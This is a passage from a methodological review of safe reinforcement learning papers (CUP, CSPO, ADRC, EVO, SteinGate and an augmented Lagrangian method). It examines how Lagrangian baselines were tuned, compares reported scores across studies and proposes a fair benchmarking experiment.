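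| Task (limit) | CUP | Lagrangian baseline, CUP paper | Lagrangian baseline, FOCOPS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 1,744 | none compliant | 1,291 |
| Hopper (83) | 2,026 | 1,025 | 1,434 |
| Humanoid (20) | 1,067 | 308 | 4,062 |
| Humanoid Circle (50) | 769 | 243 | 698 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 33 | none compliant | none compliant |

The CUP paper's baselines were weak, since older baselines did better on all four tasks where a comparison is possible. Against the older baselines, CUP's lead shrinks from 98% to 41% on Hopper and from more than threefold to 10% on Humanoid Circle. On Humanoid the lead disappears, although CUP might have scored higher in the older setup, as other methods did.

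The FOCOPS paper has a weak baseline, PPO-Lag on Humanoid. But Zhang, Vuong and Ross also reported TRPO-Lag, a far stronger baseline, so readers can see that FOCOPS beat it by only 12%. No independent study has used their tasks with the same definition of cost, so their other baseline scores are harder to check.

### How four recent papers set up their baselines

Four papers from 2025 and 2026 report advantages over Lagrangian methods, and two of them extend CPO. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces EVO, which adds a safety margin, estimated from the highest-cost episodes, to the predicted average cost. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution of acceptable costs. While the recent costs differ too much from that distribution, the algorithm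 ignores reward and only reduces cost.

The other two papers change how the weight on cost responds to violations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, set the multiplier with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from control engineering that estimates outside disturbances and cancels them. *CSPO* keeps the plain multiplier but adds a temporary extra weight whenever the predicted cost exceeds the limit. The extra weight is

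α × excess cost / (size of the cost gradient)²,

so the correction is stronger where a change in the policy has little effect on cost. The user sets α between 0 and 1.

| Paper | Code for Lagrangian baselines | Settings of Lagrangian baselines | Settings of the new method | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (EVO) | Not stated | Not stated | Partly listed; the margin adapts during training | 6 |
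| Chemingui and colleagues (SteinGate) | OmniSafe | Library defaults, no search | One set for all tasks | 6 |
| Zhang and colleagues (ADRC) | OmniSafe | Library defaults | One set listed; effects of three settings tested | 5 |
| *CSPO* | OmniSafe | One set for all tasks | α = 0.3 for navigation, 0.85 for velocity | 5 |

All four papers used a cost limit of 25 in their main comparisons. The EVO, SteinGate and CSPO papers trained for 10 million steps and also tested their new methods at other cost limits. They did not run the Lagrangian baselines at those limits, so it is unclear whether the new methods' advantage depends on the limit.

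None of the four papers describes choosing the Lagrangian settings by a search. The 2017 CPO paper did slightly more, using the better of two multiplier learning rates for its baseline.

### Checking CSPO's baseline

*CSPO* is the easiest of the four papers to check because it gives numerical scores for PPO-Lag on nine tasks. The best evidence on velocity tasks comes from *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which searched for good PPO-Lag settings on three of *CSPO*'s tasks, with the same cost limit and training length. The table shows return and cost, and adds results from OmniSafe's benchmark and from Spoor and colleagues. *CSPO* does not state the level of its Goal tasks, but its scores are consistent with level 1.

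| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag in the CSPO paper | PPO-Lag elsewhere | Source of the last score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 3,224 / 20.0 | Lu and colleagues |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 3,010 / 17.3 | Lu and colleagues |
| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 607 / 22.6 | 1,675 / 18.4 | Lu and colleagues |
| Humanoid | 6,497 / 18.0 | 6,415 / 25.5 | 6,624 / 5.9 | OmniSafe |
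| PointGoal1 | 23.8 / 23.7 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 22.8 / 25.5 | Spoor and colleagues |
| CarGoal1 | 27.1 / 24.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 13.3 / 21.7 | OmniSafe |

The CSPO paper used a weak Lagrangian baseline on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Hopper, CSPO's return was nearly three times the baseline's, but only 1% higher than that of the PPO-Lag agent Lu and colleagues trained. On HalfCheetah, Lu and colleagues' PPO-Lag agent had a 50% higher return than CSPO at a similar cost. The CSPO paper also reports a better Lagrangian baseline on HalfCheetah, the PID version, which had a return of 2,798 at a cost of 24.2.

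*CSPO* averages the last 100 rounds of training and drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results, while Lu and colleagues evaluate each finished policy in ten episodes. This difference in scoring might explain a small gap, but probably not a return of 607 against 1,675. PPO-Lag's result on Hopper had a confidence interval of ±475, so some runs probably learned much better policies than others.

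On the Goal tasks, by contrast, the CSPO paper used a strong baseline. Its PPO-Lag got about two thirds more reward than OmniSafe's on PointGoal1, and twice as much on CarGoal1, though at a cost slightly over the limit. CSPO's lead on PointGoal1 was 9%, and the confidence intervals overlap.

The settings listed in *CSPO* might explain some of these differences, though no experiment has tested this. PPO-Lag made 10 passes over each batch of 20,000 steps in minibatches of 512, or at most about 390 gradient steps per batch. SafePO's settings, 40 passes in minibatches of 64, allow up to 12,500. The CSPO algorithm used the same number of passes and minibatch size as PPO-Lag, so the comparison was even in that respect. But a shared setting can suit one algorithm much better than another, as PPO's clip range did in *CRAX*.

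### ADRC and the missing PID baseline

Zhang and colleagues report that ADRC reduced the violation rate by up to 74% and average cost by up to 67%, measured during training rather than on the finished policy. Their main experiments combine three robots (Ant, Car and Racecar) with four navigation tasks. They compare ADRC with the plain Lagrange multiplier and its PID version on four backbones.

ADRC first replaces the cost limit with a moving target, r, which starts at the agent's initial cost and gradually approaches the limit. It then sets the multiplier from the current deviation from r, the accumulated deviation and the rate of change. The gains are

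- K_P = k_ap + ω k_ad for the current deviation,
- K_I = ω k_ap for the accumulated deviation,
- K_D = k_ad + ω for the rate of change.

The user chooses k_ap and k_ad, while the algorithm estimates ω during training from how the cost behaves. Zhang and colleagues show that the PID Lagrangian is a special case of this rule. This means that once r has settled at the limit, ADRC is itself a PID controller, with gains that can be far larger than the baseline's:

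| Controller | K_P | K_I | K_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID baseline, default gains | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| ADRC with ω = 1 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 1.01 |
| ADRC with ω = 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 10.01 |

The last two rows use the paper's listed values, k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01, with illustrative values of ω. A comparison with the default PID controller therefore changes both the target and the gains. A PID baseline with higher fixed gains would show how much of the improvement comes from the gains alone.

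An experiment that removed parts of ADRC gives a partial answer. With the default PID controller, 79% of PPO training episodes on the Racecar's Goal task exceeded the limit. This fell to 65% with ADRC without the moving target, and to 33% with full ADRC, so the moving target mattered more than the gains in this test. However, full ADRC averaged 47% on the same task in the main experiment, with a standard deviation of 22 points, so a difference of 14 points could be chance.

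An agent can also lower its violation rate by keeping its average cost further below the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and episodic cost is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15. An agent that averages exactly 25 satisfies the constraint but exceeds the limit in half of its episodes. If it averages 20 with the same standard deviation, it exceeds the limit in 37% of them. ADRC often had a much lower average cost than the baselines. On the Ant's Circle task with PPO, where the limit was 25, it averaged 3.2 during training, compared with 17.3 for the plain multiplier. Running the baselines with a lower limit would show how much of the reduction in violations requires a new controller.

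Zhang and colleagues also report final scores with PPO on the Swimmer velocity task. ADRC reached a reward of 29.4 at a cost of 16.8, and the PID version reached 30.1 at a cost of 22.4. Both met the cost limit, so ADRC's gain was a lower cost at about the same reward. In the CSPO paper, the PID version reached a reward of 67.1 on Swimmer at a cost of 24.7. This suggests that both rewards in the ADRC paper are low, but the confidence interval of ±47 makes it weak evidence.

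### EVO and SteinGate

The papers on EVO and SteinGate show their Lagrangian results only as training curves in an appendix, so there are no final scores to compare with other studies. Gao and colleagues report that PPO-Lag oscillated strongly and that both it and RCPO often broke the limit. Chemingui and colleagues write that PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag stayed above the limit for long periods. The violations look less severe in the finished policies from OmniSafe's benchmark, which has the same training length. Its PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag finished with average costs between 21.7 and 26.8 on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1.

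These baselines are untuned or undocumented, but nothing shows that they were weak. A larger problem is that their goal differs from that of the new methods. EVO and SteinGate are designed to keep nearly every episode within the limit, whereas a Lagrangian method with a limit of 25 is meant to bring the average to 25. On PointGoal1, 99% of SteinGate's late training episodes stayed within the limit, compared with 26% of CPO's. SteinGate's average return in those episodes was 9.8, about half of CPO's 19.2. A designer who wants few episodes above 25 could lower TRPO-Lag's limit to 10 or 15, but neither paper reports that baseline.

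EVO also has more in common with the Lagrangian methods than its name suggests. A variable ν determines how far into the tail of the cost distribution its safety margin reaches. Gao and colleagues update it by

new ν = max(0, ν + η (J_C − d)),

which has the same form as the plain multiplier update. EVO uses the result to widen the margin instead of raising the weight on cost, but ν still increases only after the average cost has exceeded the limit.

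EVO later became a baseline itself. Gao and colleagues had described its performance on the navigation tasks as comparable to CPO's. When Chemingui and colleagues ran the official code, EVO kept almost every episode within the limit but earned far less on the Goal tasks:

| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 19.2 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 22.9 | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| PointCircle1 | 47.2 | 44.3 | 46.2 |
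| CarCircle1 | 18.2 | 15.6 | 16.8 |

These are average returns in episodes that stayed within the limit. The official code left nine settings undocumented, so Chemingui and colleagues chose values using the paper's descriptions and a limited search. The low scores could mean that the original result was fragile or that they didn't find the right values. Either way, SteinGate's threefold lead over EVO on PointGoal1 has the same weakness as a lead over a poorly tuned PPO-Lag.

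### A paper that altered its baselines

Lu and colleagues are a separate case because they aim for a stronger guarantee and do not claim higher returns than PPO-Lag. Many convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods apply only to a mixture, a policy picked at random from all those stored during training. In practice, people deploy the last policy. Lu and colleagues prove that, in simpler settings than deep neural networks, their method's last policy converges to the best policy that satisfies the constraints.

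The method is an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty for excess cost to the usual objective. For a cost constraint, the resulting weight on cost is

max(0, λ + β (J_C − d)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.01, the weight is 0.75 at a cost of 50 and 0.40 at a cost of 15. The added term responds to the current violation, like the proportional term of a PID controller.

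For their velocity experiments, Lu and colleagues removed a feature of OmniSafe's Lagrangian code that divides the combined objective by 1 + λ. They describe it as one of several "heavily tuned heuristics" that lack theoretical support. Their own method does not need the division, and they removed it from all baselines for consistency and fairness. The table gives return and cost, averaged over five seeds:

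| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Lagrangian with SPMA | 3,202 / 22.3 | 2,933 / 24.3 | 1,687 / 18.9 |
| Augmented Lagrangian with PPO | 3,043 / 27.4 | 2,934 / 17.9 | 1,644 / 15.1 |
| PPO-Lag without the division | 3,224 / 20.0 | 3,010 / 17.3 | 1,675 / 18.4 |
| CPO | 3,011 / 13.7 | 2,686 / 31.2 | 1,683 / 28.9 |

SPMA is a newer alternative to PPO. Lu and colleagues reasonably call their results comparable to the baselines. With the same PPO backbone, PPO-Lag earned slightly more reward than the augmented Lagrangian on all three tasks. Lu and colleagues also say that the SPMA version satisfied the constraint most consistently, but their results do not support this. PPO-Lag had a lower average cost on all three tasks, and its worst recorded result was better on Ant and HalfCheetah.

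Removing the division evidently did not ruin PPO-Lag on these tasks. Lu and colleagues did not report PPO-Lag's results with the division, or the size of its multiplier, so the precise effect of removing it is unknown. If λ stayed near 0.1, the division would have changed the objective by only about 9%. On a navigation task that needs a multiplier of 5 or 10, removing the division could change PPO-Lag's results much more, in either direction. The change does not affect CPO, which has no running multiplier.

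The reason for removing the division is also open to dispute. The division adds no hyperparameter, and Zhang and colleagues use it in ADRC to stabilise learning. A paper can reasonably test an algorithm in its textbook form, but it should also report results for the library's version, since most users would run that one.

Lu and colleagues tuned PPO-Lag more than any of the four papers above did. Their listed grid for PPO-Lag has 72 combinations, covering the clip range, the group size and the learning rates of the policy and the multiplier. The grids for their own methods are larger, with 216 combinations for the PPO version and 504 for SPMA. They ran CPO with a single set of hyperparameter values, so its violations on HalfCheetah and Hopper are weak evidence of how a tuned CPO would perform.

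They cannot have tried every combination within their stated budget of 800 processor-hours. At about 4 processor-hours per run, that allowed about 200 runs, and the main results took 60 of them. Even so, this partial search produced the best PPO-Lag scores in the CSPO table for HalfCheetah and Hopper.

### The case for using defaults

Shared default settings are a defensible standard. Chemingui and colleagues say they avoided task-specific tuning to keep the comparison fair and isolate the effect of their own mechanism. Defaults are easy to reproduce and leave researchers less room to favour their own method. Researchers who tune the baseline for a comparison with their own algorithm could also do so half-heartedly, and readers would have trouble noticing.

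Default results are also useful to practitioners. If PPO-Lag needs 72 trials to match another method's first attempt, the other method is better for anyone who cannot run that many. On a physical robot, every trial also risks damage. There is some evidence that ADRC has this advantage. On the Racecar's Goal task, Zhang and colleagues varied k_ap a hundredfold, and even the worst value gave fewer violations than either baseline at its defaults.

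But showing that one method is more robust requires varying the settings of both. ADRC's violation rate ranged from 20% to 70% across those values of k_ap, so it is sensitive to that setting, and Zhang and colleagues compared this range with single default settings for PPO-Lag and the PID version. *CSPO* makes a better comparison by varying the multiplier's starting value and learning rate for both CSPO and PPO-Lag, with four values of each. CSPO's results changed less. However, CSPO still requires choosing α, and the paper uses different values for navigation and velocity tasks. An automatic rule for α gave similar safety but did not consistently improve reward over a well-tuned fixed value.

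The strongest point in favour of the new methods is that final scores miss what happens during training. CSPO returned to the limit faster than PPO-Lag and the PID version on all nine tasks. These are some of the average recovery times, in rounds of training:

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lag | PID Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Ant | 5.2 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
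| HalfCheetah | 8.2 | 26.3 | 9.3 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |

CSPO also had fewer violations than PPO-Lag on seven of the nine tasks. The exceptions were PointButton, where CSPO had about a quarter more, and Ant, where the counts were almost equal. The gain on PointGoal is especially convincing because PPO-Lag's final score there was strong. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the slow recovery may be another sign that the baseline was badly trained.

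ADRC's advantage during training was also consistent across PPO and TRPO. With TRPO on the Racecar's Goal task, the violation rate was 64% for the plain multiplier, 49% for the PID version and 34% for ADRC. The PID version, an existing Lagrangian method run at its default settings, therefore achieved about half of ADRC's improvement over the plain multiplier. The results were less consistent with DDPG and TD3, two backbones that reuse old experience. On the Car's Button task, every version with these backbones exceeded the limit in about 99% or more of episodes.

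### An experiment that would decide

A fair test would give every method the same search budget, measured in training steps, and tune the backbone's settings as well as the multiplier's. It would also match backbones, so a method built on CPO would be compared against TRPO-Lag, and a method built on PPO against both PPO-Lag and a PID controller with tuned gains.

Equal tuning budgets matter because the best of many noisy results looks better than it is. Suppose all settings of an algorithm are equally good, so their measured scores differ only by chance. The best of 5 settings will exceed the true average by about 1.2 standard errors, the best of 72 by about 2.4 and the best of 504 by about 3.0. If the standard error is 2% of the score, the best of 504 settings appears 6% better than it is. To remove this bias, researchers should choose settings with one group of seeds and report results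 from new ones. They should also fix the selection rule in advance, for example the highest return among settings that satisfy the safety constraint.

After the search, each method should run at two or three cost limits per task, with at least ten seeds. Keeping the chosen settings fixed across limits would show whether they transfer. These runs would also give a curve of return against cost for each method, so a cautious method could be compared with a baseline at the same average cost. For methods such as EVO and SteinGate, the comparison should instead match the share of episodes within the limit.

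The study should report each method's score at default settings, its tuned score and the spread of scores over all the settings tried. If a new method leads at its defaults but not after tuning, its advantage is ease of use. If it still leads after tuning, the algorithm itself is probably better on those tasks. Comparing total excess cost during training between runs with similar final returns would test the claim that new methods learn more safely.

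Such a study is feasible. For each of five methods on each of eight tasks, it would search 30 settings with three seeds each, then run the chosen setting with ten new seeds at each of three limits, for a total of 4,800 runs. At 10 million steps per run, that is 48 billion steps, a little over half of what Spoor and colleagues used to study three ways of setting the multiplier.
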